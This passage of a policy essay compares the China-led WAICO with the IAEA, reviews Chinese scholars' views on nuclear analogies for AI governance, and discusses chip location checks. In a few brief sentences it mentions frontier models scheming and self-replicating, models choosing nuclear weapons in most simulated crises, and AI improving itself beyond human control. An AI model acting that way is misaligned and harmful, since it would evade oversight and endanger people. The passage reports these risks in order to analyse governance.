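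It is uncertain whether the treaty was in force by then. Klerk.ru says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Chinese officials have described WAICO as established since July. In practice, WAICO consisted of a signed treaty and a host city at the end of 2026.

### WAICO and the IAEA side by side

The WAICO column below is based on the Chinese and Russian summaries and the RCC's list of functions. Where it says "None mentioned", the treaty itself could still contain provisions that these sources omit.

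| | IAEA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own treaty, the Statute; founded in 1957 | Its own treaty, signed in July 2026; China and Russia have approved it |
| Relation to the UN | Independent; reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when necessary | Independent; follows the purposes of the UN Charter; no duty to report mentioned |
| Membership | Open to states inside or outside the UN | 38 signatories; China invites others to join |
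| Mandate | Promote peaceful nuclear technology and keep it out of weapons | Promote AI cooperation and governance; widen access to AI |
| Inspection | Accounting, monitoring and visits by inspectors | None mentioned |
| Standards | Safety standards, which bind the agency's own operations and those it assists | Common technical standards, so that systems work together |
| Technical assistance | Help with research, training and power generation | Exchange of technology and experience, joint research and teaching, support for open-source software |
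| Enforcement | The Board can report a breach to the Security Council; the agency can suspend privileges | None mentioned |

WAICO resembles the IAEA in sharing technology, but nothing in the public record shows that it has any means of checking how states use that technology, as the IAEA does. The row on standards is also a weaker match than it appears, because a technical standard may ensure that a hospital in Zambia can run Chinese and Brazilian software on the same machines without setting a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

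Under the nuclear bargain, countries that receive technical help also accept inspections. WAICO seems to offer help without requiring them. This makes it easier to join, but it might also weaken a future inspection agency's ability to use such help as an inducement, because a government that already gets free models and training in Shanghai has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for the same things elsewhere.

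The IAEA's exchange of help for inspection would also work differently for AI. The IAEA checks the countries that receive nuclear help because they could divert it to a bomb. Countries that receive help from WAICO, such as Laos and Lesotho, are unlikely to build a superintelligence with what they learn. The developers that worry Altman and Guterres are in the countries that would give the help, so inspections would have to cover the donors. Free training would not persuade China to accept checks, so WAICO would have to offer it something else that it wants.

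The IAEA's history is more hopeful, because it shows that an organisation that begins by sharing technology can take on harder work when its members want it to. The agency had little general authority to inspect until the NPT took effect, thirteen years after its founding. But the IAEA's founders had written safeguards into its Statute from the start, so the treaty could rely on an existing institution. If the summaries are a fair guide, WAICO's members would first have to agree that verification is part of its job.

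### How a Tsinghua study placed WAICO before it existed

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), the fullest academic study of the organisation, compares it with 14 other instruments and institutions in AI governance, from the EU's AI Act to the African Union's AI strategy. The study records who may join each one, how much of an organisation exists, and which principles it emphasises.

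They scored the emphasis on each principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the principles in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0, the same as a BRICS statement on AI and above China's own 2023 Initiative, which scored +1.5. The UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel scored 0.0, the Bletchley summit −1.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO's design is unusual because it combines membership open to any state, no political test for entry, and an agenda built around development. Of the other fourteen scored, only China's Initiative has the same combination, and it is a declaration without an organisation.

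The index adds the scores for three principles (sovereignty, development and openness) and subtracts the scores for two (safety and rights). It therefore runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. It does not measure how seriously an institution takes safety. WAICO could have reached +2.0 with full marks for every principle except rights and nothing for rights, or with full marks for two of the first three principles and nothing for the rest, including safety.

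The second score, which is more useful here, gives each institution up to five points. Guey and colleagues based it on whether the institution had a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. WAICO got 1, joint last with the Initiative and the BRICS statement, neither of which is an organisation. The EU's AI Act got 5. They did not score the IAEA, but it would also get 5.

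Both scores describe WAICO when it was still a proposal. The draft is dated June 2026, a month before the signing, and lists a Chinese government news report on Li's speech as the source for WAICO's scores. Several of WAICO's comparators are negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific than speeches. The formalization score is already out of date because WAICO now has a treaty and a list of founding members. The treaty may also set voting rules and a budget. The orientation score might change too, because the agreement's stated aims include safety.

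Four of the five researchers, including the first three named, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a leading state university. They declare no competing interests, and they gave the Chinese government's project a low score, 1 out of 5. It is still reasonable to want researchers elsewhere to repeat the study, because the team did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores, chose only 15 of more than a hundred cases, and has so far produced only a draft paper. They have released their data so that others can repeat the work.

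They also correctly predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies that ties membership to democratic values, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Their last prediction was that the founding arrangements would impose no political condition on members. This fits the summaries, but confirming it would require checking the treaty's admission terms.

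One of their findings supports China's case for a new body. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in the sample puts development at the centre of its agenda, and most scored zero on this measure. Six of the other seven, including the UN's and UNESCO's, scored high. Beijing is therefore right that the Western-led groups have this gap, though opinions may differ on how it has filled it.

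### A Shanghai organisation and the claims of the UN

In 2023 Xi Jinping backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. WAICO, however, is independent of the UN. A Chinese premier proposed it at a Chinese conference, and Chinese officials gathered the signatures. Either WAICO is the institution Xi had in mind and was set up outside the UN framework, or the UN institution has not yet been created.

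Beijing says WAICO and the UN have different jobs. In the Action Plan, China treats the UN as the "main channel" and supports the early operation of its dialogue and scientific panel on AI. Klerk.ru likewise reports that WAICO treats the UN as the central forum and helps members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint projects. On this account, governments would negotiate rules at the UN and get practical help from WAICO in Shanghai. The foreign ministry maintained this position after the signing.

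Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres at the conference describing WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative. This endorsement from the head of the UN makes it difficult to argue that the organisation is an attack on the UN. But he also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Anyone may apply to join WAICO, so it is not one of the exclusive clubs that Chinese diplomats complain about, but it is not universal, since it has about a fifth of the UN's members.

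The treaty also divides the jobs less clearly than the explanation does. The foreign ministry's summary lists "global governance" among WAICO's aims alongside cooperation. If the organisation harmonises technical standards for 38 countries, it will be making rules of a sort, in a field that the Action Plan left mainly to the International Telecommunication Union and similar bodies. China already trains foreign officials through its group of friendly states at the UN, so WAICO partly duplicates that work.

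Guey and colleagues see a risk that the UN and WAICO could compete for the loyalty of poorer countries, since the UN anchors its AI work in human rights while WAICO emphasises sovereignty and development. They see this as part of a familiar pattern in which states unhappy with existing institutions build new ones to contest the rules. However, they think it more likely that WAICO's members will agree a common position in Shanghai and take it to larger forums, which would make WAICO more a caucus with a permanent base than a rival source of rules. The sceptics they cite ask more practical questions, such as who will fund WAICO and who will make its decisions.

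The view that the organization serves as a caucus is persuasive, partly because a caucus benefits both sides. Developing countries get training and more influence, and China can discuss proposals with a group of governments before those proposals reach the General Assembly. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW says that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race, and that it has been making headway in Southeast Asia by offering to build skills there. Seven countries in the region have signed.

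At the conference, Xi called WAICO a major move to answer the call of the Global South. In his speech, as printed in People's Daily (2026), he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to keep algorithmic decisions safe. The first of his four proposals was to encourage open-source development and shared innovation.

There is also a practical defence of going outside the UN. The United States has told the Security Council that it will not accept international control of AI. WAICO did not need American agreement, and a body that did might never open. But the same defence would have worked for an organisation with some power to check its members, and China could have offered its own laboratories for the first inspections. Instead, it founded one that, as far as public accounts show, places no requirements on them.

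## Chinese scholars on whether AI is like nuclear technology

Chinese officials avoid discussing the IAEA as a model for AI, but Chinese scholars have openly debated the nuclear comparison. The most thorough critics are Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in a Peking University journal, Su and Jia (2025) argue that strict, nuclear-style limits on access to AI would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. They also argue that these controls would miss the serious cases, because AI's dangers arise differently from nuclear ones.

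Su and Jia mainly criticize Western figures, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to restrict the open release of frontier models, and the American strategists Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to stop an AI arms race. They say Guterres borrowed from the two strategists when he raised an IAEA-style agency at the Security Council in July 2023, but the essay they cite dates from October 2023, so it cannot have been his source. The error matters a little because OpenAI had published a more specific plan in May, with inspection only above a threshold, and Su and Jia do not discuss it. They mostly argue against the looser idea that a dangerous technology calls for nuclear-style control.

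Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology look alike, in that both could transform societies or cause a catastrophe, and both seem to need rules urgently. They think the comparison rests on a theory in international relations that countries rise by being first to master a "leading sector" technology, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. Against this theory, they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who stresses how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Electrification, for example, took about fifty years to raise productivity growth. If spread matters this much, two technologies that spread differently probably need different rules. Su and Jia then draw three contrasts between AI and nuclear technology.

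| | Nuclear technology | AI, according to Su and Jia |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A few controlled sites, limited uses | Open-source work, uses nobody can list in advance |
| Danger | Regulators know what it is but not where it lies ("information asymmetry") | Nobody knows what it is or where it lies ("common ignorance") |
| Control | One central authority | Many overlapping institutions and different national rules |

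### Does AI spread like solar power?

Su and Jia contrast how nuclear technology and AI are produced, using a comparison from the environmental campaigner Denis Hayes. Hayes wrote in 1977 that nuclear technology needed a central authority because its free spread would cause irreparable harm, while solar power suited loose, self-organised management. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power. They argue that nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories, whereas AI researchers rely on open code and build on one another's work. A reactor also has a narrow range of uses, while much of AI's value comes from people in many fields finding uses for it, so no government can decide those uses in advance.

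The comparison leaves out half of Hayes's reasoning. He distinguished the two technologies by what would happen if they spread freely, whereas Su and Jia distinguish them by how easily they spread. By Hayes's test, a future model that could do irreparable harm would belong with nuclear technology, however easy it was to copy.

Their description of production fits most AI, but not the training of the most capable models, which takes scarce chips and large, visible data centres. In *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理*, written some time after September 2023, Lu Chuanying said that AI's reliance on large models, computing power and data makes it "easy to monopolise". Lu was then at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-backed think tank. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told People's Daily in July 2026 that "perhaps only China and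 the United States" had the resources to develop large models at the frontier (translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, 2026). Su and Jia also note that computing power became a bottleneck only with large language models. They offer this as evidence that AI is unpredictable, but it also means that production at the frontier has become more concentrated.

Part of Su and Jia's contrast between AI and nuclear technology still holds for openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share the model. Su and Jia cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, arguing that its open models make a technological blockade pointless. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by the American scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, makes a similar case and adds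 reasons to doubt that chips can be controlled as uranium is. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.

A few companies train the strongest models in a few places, but if they publish the weights, copies can go anywhere. Solar power is therefore a fair comparison for how published models spread, but a poor one for how they are trained.

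### Dangers that nobody can specify

Nuclear regulators know that the main danger is someone turning material into a weapon, but they don't know who has the material or where it is. IAEA inspectors exist largely to reduce this gap, which Su and Jia call information asymmetry. With AI, they argue, neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what will go wrong, in which field or how badly. They add that nuclear powers could compete with each other and still agree to stop others from getting the bomb, whereas the AI powers have not agreed on a line that nobody should cross.

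Chinese scholars' most persuasive contrast is that inspectors can weigh plutonium, but governments have not agreed on a comparable quantity to measure for AI. A clean report on an AI laboratory would also mean less than one on a reactor, because the inspectors might have tested for the wrong thing.

Even so, "common ignorance" overstates the problem. Xue sorts the risks into malicious use, loss of human control, and disruption of society, and says that the first two have already begun to appear. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao, an arms-control specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists scheming and self-replication by frontier models among the things that could escalate a conflict. Researchers can at least try to test for such behaviour, even if the tests are crude.

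AI also involves information asymmetry, because the company that trained a model knows far more about it than its own government does, let alone a foreign one. Inspection could narrow that gap even if some dangers remained unknown to everyone, but inspectors would have to test models broadly and collect accident reports instead of counting nuclear material. A government that does not know what to expect from a technology also has more reason to watch it closely.

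Su and Jia conclude that people must learn to live with uncertainty, and point out that AI can stabilise societies as well as disrupt them. Xue partly agrees, saying that past experience will not solve new problems. But he does not think every uncertainty is tolerable. If AI systems began to improve themselves without engineers, nobody could know how capable they would become, and he called that "a stage that must be avoided".

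### One authority or many

Su and Jia observe that the EU, the United States, Britain and China are all building different systems of AI regulation, and they see little reason to expect these to converge. Governments already use risk tiers, audits and "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new products). Su and Jia call the result a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. They cite a 2018 article by Lu Chuanying and the American researcher John Mallery for the idea, which has supporters in China. Gui's *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* (2024) examines how to build one.

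This accurately describes AI governance in 2025, but it is weaker as an argument against an agency. The variety of national rules shows what governments have managed so far and is little evidence of what the danger requires. Countries with different rules could also still accept a common check. Belfield's proposed agency, for example, would work on top of national rules.

Su and Jia also make nuclear control sound more unified than it is. The work is split between the IAEA, the NPT, the Security Council and the export controls of supplier countries, so it looks rather like a regime complex too. The remaining difference is that most states agree on what counts as a nuclear violation, while the AI powers have not agreed on what would count as an AI violation.

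### Two misreadings

Su and Jia think people use the analogy partly out of habit. Many scholars of military AI used to study nuclear weapons, and specialists had already compared cyber weapons and drones to nuclear weapons. Su and Jia think this habit leads to two errors.

One mistake, which Su and Jia call the "disruptive technology" error, is to treat AI and nuclear technology as alike because both stand out from the other technologies of their time, but they can stand out in different ways. Su and Jia draw on the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who holds that a sound analogy matches the relations between the parts of two things, and that surface similarity is not enough.

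They expect three kinds of damage from this error. It gives AI political importance that the technology alone would not have. It turns AI into a security matter, which pushes research towards secrecy and away from open source. It also draws money and talent from other fields, so a country may miss the next breakthrough. They recall that before 2022 many people doubted AI would be transformative at all.

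The criticism works against loose talk of AI as the new atom bomb, but less well against the agency proposals if one applies Gentner's own standard. Bomb programmes need scarce material and frontier AI developers need scarce chips, and both must use them in facilities (data centres, in the case of AI) that others can find before a weapon or dangerous model exists. These relations match for as long as training requires large numbers of these chips.

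Su and Jia come close to accepting this. They write that governments should control the important components through which AI could spread, rather than AI in its finished form, because it is built into so many products. They argue that this would preserve the incentive to innovate and still allow strong supervision. They also say that AI governance has to cover integrated circuits, algorithms and data. Advocates of monitoring computing power would agree with most of that. Su and Jia then reject chip embargoes, citing the American export rule of January 2025. The two positions are consistent if governments track chips without withholding them, but Su and Jia do not say which kind of control they want.

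The other error is to see the rivalry between the United States and China as a second Cold War. The two countries depend on each other's economies, in a world with several centres of power, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union led separate blocs that traded little, and each saw the other's gain as its own loss. Su and Jia worry that Cold War language makes both governments feel they have to win, and so helps bring about an arms race. It also leaves out smaller states and companies, which have to take part in any workable arrangement for AI.

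They are right about trade, but interdependence supports their case less when it comes to the most advanced models. If Xue is correct that only two countries can build the strongest models, a deal to inspect those models is mainly a matter for those two countries, however their relationship is described. Nuclear agreements did not depend on the absence of trade either. Hatz recounts an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from limiting the bomb's spread. Washington and Beijing could reach a similar view of AI and go on trading, although Boudreaux thinks this unlikely until they agree on what stability in AI would mean.

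Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, draws a different lesson from the same history. In a November 2019 speech at a Beijing forum, published as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020), she recalled that the two superpowers accepted some restraint only after crises that in some cases threatened humanity. She asked whether the world needed "an even bigger crisis" to find the right path. Su and Jia note that the Cuban missile crisis drove nuclear control forward, and they count the lack of such a crisis in AI as another difference between the two cases, whereas Fu treats waiting for a crisis as a mistake. Her use of the history seems better, since an inspectorate is meant to act before a disaster.

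### Would memories of the NPT start a race?

Su and Jia warn that nuclear-style rules for AI would remind countries that developed AI late of how the NPT restricted latecomers. Fearing that they would be restricted too, governments would try to get ahead before the rules matured, which would waste resources and feed an arms race.

The history lends this some support. The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A state a few years slower than China could join only by promising never to acquire nuclear weapons.

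Whether an AI agreement would have the same effect depends on its terms. The NPT rewarded states that built nuclear weapons early, so a rule that froze the ranking of AI powers, as OpenAI's suggested cap on frontier growth might, would encourage states to race ahead before it took effect. A rule that put inspectors in every laboratory above a threshold would not create that incentive, because latecomers would face the same inspections as leaders.

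Few countries could join the race, however much they resent the rules, because most lack the chips or engineers to reach the frontier quickly. The warning fits China best, which has the means to speed up and reason to suspect that others want to keep it in its current position. This is a good argument for including China when governments write the rules, and for the "equal rules" that Beijing has asked for since 2023.

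### Inspecting training and banning spread

Most of Su and Jia's arguments count against a general ban on the spread of AI. Such a ban would hold back useful applications in hospitals, farms and schools, fail once somebody published a good model, and divide the world into countries that are allowed to have AI and countries that are not. Countries could avoid these problems and still have large training runs inspected, because inspections at a few dozen data centres would not stop a farmer from using a chatbot.

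Open release even strengthens the case for an early check. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot withdraw them as it could a service running on its own computers. If the model is dangerous, outsiders can do little about it after publication, when it is no longer in one place.

The serious threats to inspection are technical, and Su and Jia barely discuss them. Belfield concedes that cheaper or scattered training could leave inspectors with no obvious place to visit. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that open models a little behind the frontier will be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, in which case watching only the leading models would miss much of the harm. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Any threshold for inspection would be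 somewhat arbitrary and would need frequent revision.

Su and Jia name Horowitz as an example of a scholar whose background in nuclear studies makes him prone to comparing AI with nuclear technology, yet he rejected the comparison in print the same year. Su and Jia also take many of their supporting arguments from American and Canadian authors. A Chinese scholar who doubts the nuclear model may therefore find the technical objections convincing, and is not necessarily defending Chinese interests.

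### Chinese scholars who keep part of the analogy

Su and Jia do not speak for Chinese scholars as a whole. The other scholars whose views bear on the analogy are also a small sample, about a dozen people, most of them at universities and institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and several cite one another or write together. None works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large government think tank, or at the military's National University of Defense Technology, where specialists might care more about secrecy. Some write in English for foreign readers. Their views cover a range of respectable opinion in China but do not establish which view most specialists hold.

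Some Chinese scholars do compare AI to nuclear weapons. Lu repeats Kissinger's view that only nuclear weapons, cyber technology and AI are truly strategic, and describes AI as combining the destructive power of nuclear weapons with the constant, widespread vulnerability of cyber technology. He also likens AI to the steam engine. He blames fears of human extinction partly on science fiction, and concludes that a great power must stay at the forefront of AI while spending more on safety and governance, not that states should hold AI back. This supports one of Su and Jia's worries, because a scholar who compares AI to nuclear weapons can easily end up recommending that his country develop AI faster.

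Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, are more detached. Three of the four work at Tsinghua. They describe three approaches to military AI: applying the lessons of arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons completely, and setting rules on how the technology develops. They expect none to prevail in the short term. Su and Jia (2025) cite this article for the US–Soviet parallel, which they reject. They also cite Feng Shuai and two colleagues (2024) for the view that AI, like nuclear technology, needs strict control to prevent disorderly spread.

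The scholar who borrows most from nuclear practice is Jiang. His subject in May 2026 was the danger that AI could set off a nuclear war, and he cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He takes several measures from existing institutions:

- "Fail-safe" reviews, in which each country examines the safety of its own nuclear systems and shares whatever it can discuss openly.
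- Training for other countries, on the example of the Nuclear Security Summit and the centre of excellence that China and the United States set up for nuclear security.
- Procedures for emergencies that involve drones or satellites, possibly based on the accident investigations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).
- A gradual ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons, beginning with disputed areas and ending in a treaty.

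Jiang also wants Beijing and Washington to consider promising not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems. Under these measures, states would mostly check themselves, exchange advice and talk in a crisis. None would let foreign inspectors into an AI laboratory, and Jiang admits that the measures fall "far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances". He borrows mainly from nuclear safety and crisis management, where states cooperate without giving up much control. He takes almost nothing from safeguards, the part of the nuclear system that an AI agency would most need.

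Even exchanging safety advice can be hard. According to Hatz, Ding, whose work on diffusion Su and Jia use, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China for lessons about AI. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining how a safety device worked could expose secrets. Ding evidently thinks that AI spreads differently from nuclear technology but that nuclear history is still worth studying.

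Chinese arms-control specialists have mostly focused on weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang (2025) argue that China should promote a global framework for AI armaments and improve its own ability to fight with AI. A podcast from Fu's centre at Tsinghua, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), discusses AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. These discussions are only indirectly relevant to an inspecting agency, because it would deal mainly with civilian companies.

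The nuclear order may also no longer be much of a model. Jiang (2026) wrote in *What is nuclear order?* in August that the Cold War order, in which two superpowers made the rules for everyone, has "clearly and irreversibly come to an end" and that nothing has yet replaced it. This makes it harder to argue that states should copy the whole system, though its inspection methods may still be useful.

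### The models they would rather use

Su and Jia (2025) argue that no single comparison is adequate for AI, and they suggest replacing the nuclear analogy with several, each for a different feature. They compare the way AI spreads to the spread of the internet and biotechnology, its role as an ingredient in other products to that of aspartame and polyethylene, and its general usefulness to that of electricity and the steam engine. They suggest food safety as a model for governing AI, because food rules are also varied and complicated.

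Some of these comparisons could still support inspection. Food regulators visit factories, test samples and order recalls, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens work under strict controls. A government that modelled AI regulation on food safety could reasonably adopt inspectors, tests before sale and a register of producers, though Su and Jia do not draw that conclusion.

They choose analogies partly for their effect on the public. They argue that people's fear of AI comes more from experts than from real disasters, and that an alarmed public could push governments into aggressive foreign policies. So they want experts to use comparisons that do not cause panic, and to discuss present problems as well as superintelligence. The concern is reasonable, but elsewhere in the article they criticise politicians for picking whatever history suits their purpose, and an analogy chosen to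 calm people can mislead them as badly as an alarming one.

Some scholars prefer climate policy as a model. *人工智能全球治理前景分析* (Mou and Yuan, 2026) compares AI governance with climate governance and finds that people came to recognise the risks, and governments to respond, in similar ways. On climate, scientists reached a consensus first and politicians then adopted it in stages. Of the main alternatives to the IAEA, the IPCC is closest to this model. The approach suits China's preference for gradual steps, and it addresses "common ignorance" better than an inspectorate would, since scientists would first try to establish what the dangers are. But climate policy moves slowly, which seems a poor fit for a technology that, in Xue's words, can arrive "like a tsunami".

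The civil aviation model has limited support. AI Frontiers calls ICAO a suitable model for AI standards, but Jiang uses it only for accident procedures. Searches found no Chinese scholar proposing a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, though Hatz lists that idea among the better-known Western ones. A shared laboratory would require China and the United States to share the technology they are competing over.

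Other scholars start from the United Nations. In *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) think the UN has the most potential to connect an increasingly fragmented field, and they give a scholarly argument for what is also the official position. Jiang Tianjiao is more sceptical of the UN on nuclear risk. He says that a UN resolution would carry political weight but faces geopolitical obstacles, and he proposes that China and the United States approach other nuclear-armed states through their own diplomatic channels. Xue accepts the official division of labour between the UN and WAICO, and adds that a country that ignores a UN decision will face moral condemnation. He does not explain what would happen if the country continued to ignore the decision despite the condemnation.

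According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, proposed a UN-centred framework for the risks of frontier AI, with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. The evaluations could involve foreign testers examining Chinese models, or only national institutes comparing their results. Either would give outsiders more to check than the food-safety comparison does as Su and Jia present it. The committee's proposal does not depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology.

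## The view that nonproliferation for AI would contain China

A Chinese official could accept every technical argument for inspecting AI laboratories and still refuse to admit inspectors, believing that nonproliferation-style rules would hold back China's technology. This view is common in Chinese state media and has supporters among scholars. Most of them use it to criticize American policy and companies, but very few have applied it in print to an IAEA-style agency.

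### The argument at its strongest

The argument starts with the NPT's division of states into two classes, which Su and Jia expect nuclear-style rules for AI to call to mind. In the 1960s, Beijing denounced the treaty as a device for protecting the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly, and it did not join until 1992. China's leaders objected to the superpowers deciding who could have the bomb, even though the treaty's cut-off date put China among the five states it recognized as nuclear powers.

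The countries and companies leading in AI know the most about the strongest systems, so they would have the most say over where to draw a threshold. They could propose a limit that they had already passed. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Straits Times, Lim (2026) writes that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards.

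The United States already restricts China's access to AI technology in the name of security. Chinese critics therefore expect it to widen its lead through export controls and then use a safety treaty to preserve that lead.

Whether a limit on AI progress would preserve the American lead depends on its form. If American systems scored four times as high as Chinese ones on some agreed measure, and a treaty let each country improve by at most 50% a year, the American systems would still score four times as high as long as both countries improved at the maximum rate. If the limit applied only to the world's leading system, Chinese developers could improve without restriction until they reached it. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion concerned growth at the frontier, so on a literal reading it would have let China catch up, although China would still need chips to do so and cannot freely buy the best ones.

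### What American controls show

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025), an American publication, describes the controls as "aimed at kneecapping China's development of AI", and Chinese critics see them the same way. American officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military programmes, including work on weapons of mass destruction. So Chinese companies have associated the language of nonproliferation with a ban on buying advanced chips from the start.

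Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, describes the Chinese view in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). She writes that China sees the wider American definition of national security, tighter investment screening, the export controls, and the blacklisting of Chinese companies as efforts to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

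In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China's group could buy none. The framework resembled the NPT's division of countries more than any other American measure has. Su and Jia call the framework an attempt to use the bloc-based methods of traditional arms control to build a "technology blockade circle", and predict that it will speed up China's production of substitutes.

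The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The framework is therefore weaker evidence of settled American policy. The decision changed little for China, though, because the earlier controls on chip sales to China remained.

In June 2026 Washington restricted access to AI models as well. Wang and Zhang (2026), in the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, report that the US government told Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced systems. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang say the order recalls the Cold War. But it also applied to British and Japanese users, so it is better evidence that Washington puts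 national security ahead of open access than that it wants to contain China in particular.

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals even before this order. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to bar firms anywhere whose majority owners are in places such as China. He also accused the Chinese Communist Party of seeking complete control of the most critical technologies. Anthropic is among the companies that speak most about AI safety, so its stance makes it easier for Chinese critics to treat safety and containment as one policy.

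The concern reaches senior levels of the Chinese state. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on a Newsweek article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six main AI risks in September 2026. The list included foreign restrictions on technology exports, attacks on infrastructure and the use of AI in war.

Much of the Chinese commentary only criticizes American policy. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, from March 2025, describes the chip bans and pressure on American allies as a campaign to shut China out of the global technology system. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* contrasts a world that treats AI as a strategic asset with one that treats it as a public good. CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* is milder. It accepts that countries have legitimate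 security concerns but warns that chip controls create new digital divides. These pieces help explain why Chinese readers distrust American motives, but they do not show what Chinese authors think of an international inspectorate.

### Chips that report where they are

The containment view comes closest to the question of inspection in the case of American proposals to build location checks into exported chips. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on controlled chips so that officials could catch smuggling. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring the idea.

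One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. Signals on real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the method often gives a looser limit than in this example.

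An AI treaty could use much of the same equipment. Inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips a country had, where they were, and whether thousands of them were working together on one large training run. Chips that reported this automatically could replace some visits to data centres, and governments might find this less intrusive.

The same equipment looks dangerous to Beijing. The reports would show a foreign party where China keeps its computing power, perhaps including military sites. The chip's maker would probably control the software that produces the reports, and an American maker has to obey American law. If a treaty also allowed someone to switch off chips used in violation of the rules, whoever held that power could use it in a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. Even if Chinese engineers inspected the chip and found nothing wrong, a later software update could change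 what it did.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, acted on such fears on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips. It told Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

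The regulator published no technical proof with the summons, which is therefore evidence only that it suspected a hidden switch. The summons may also have had a commercial motive, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and Washington had cleared the way for H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. Either explanation is an obstacle to verifying a treaty with American hardware. The more Washington uses location checks to enforce an embargo, the harder it will be to present them later as a neutral safeguard.

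As China makes more of its own AI chips, Chinese manufacturers would also have to build in the checks. American officials would then have to trust reports from hardware made by companies that answer to Beijing, and they would probably be just as suspicious.

### Chinese reactions to specific proposals

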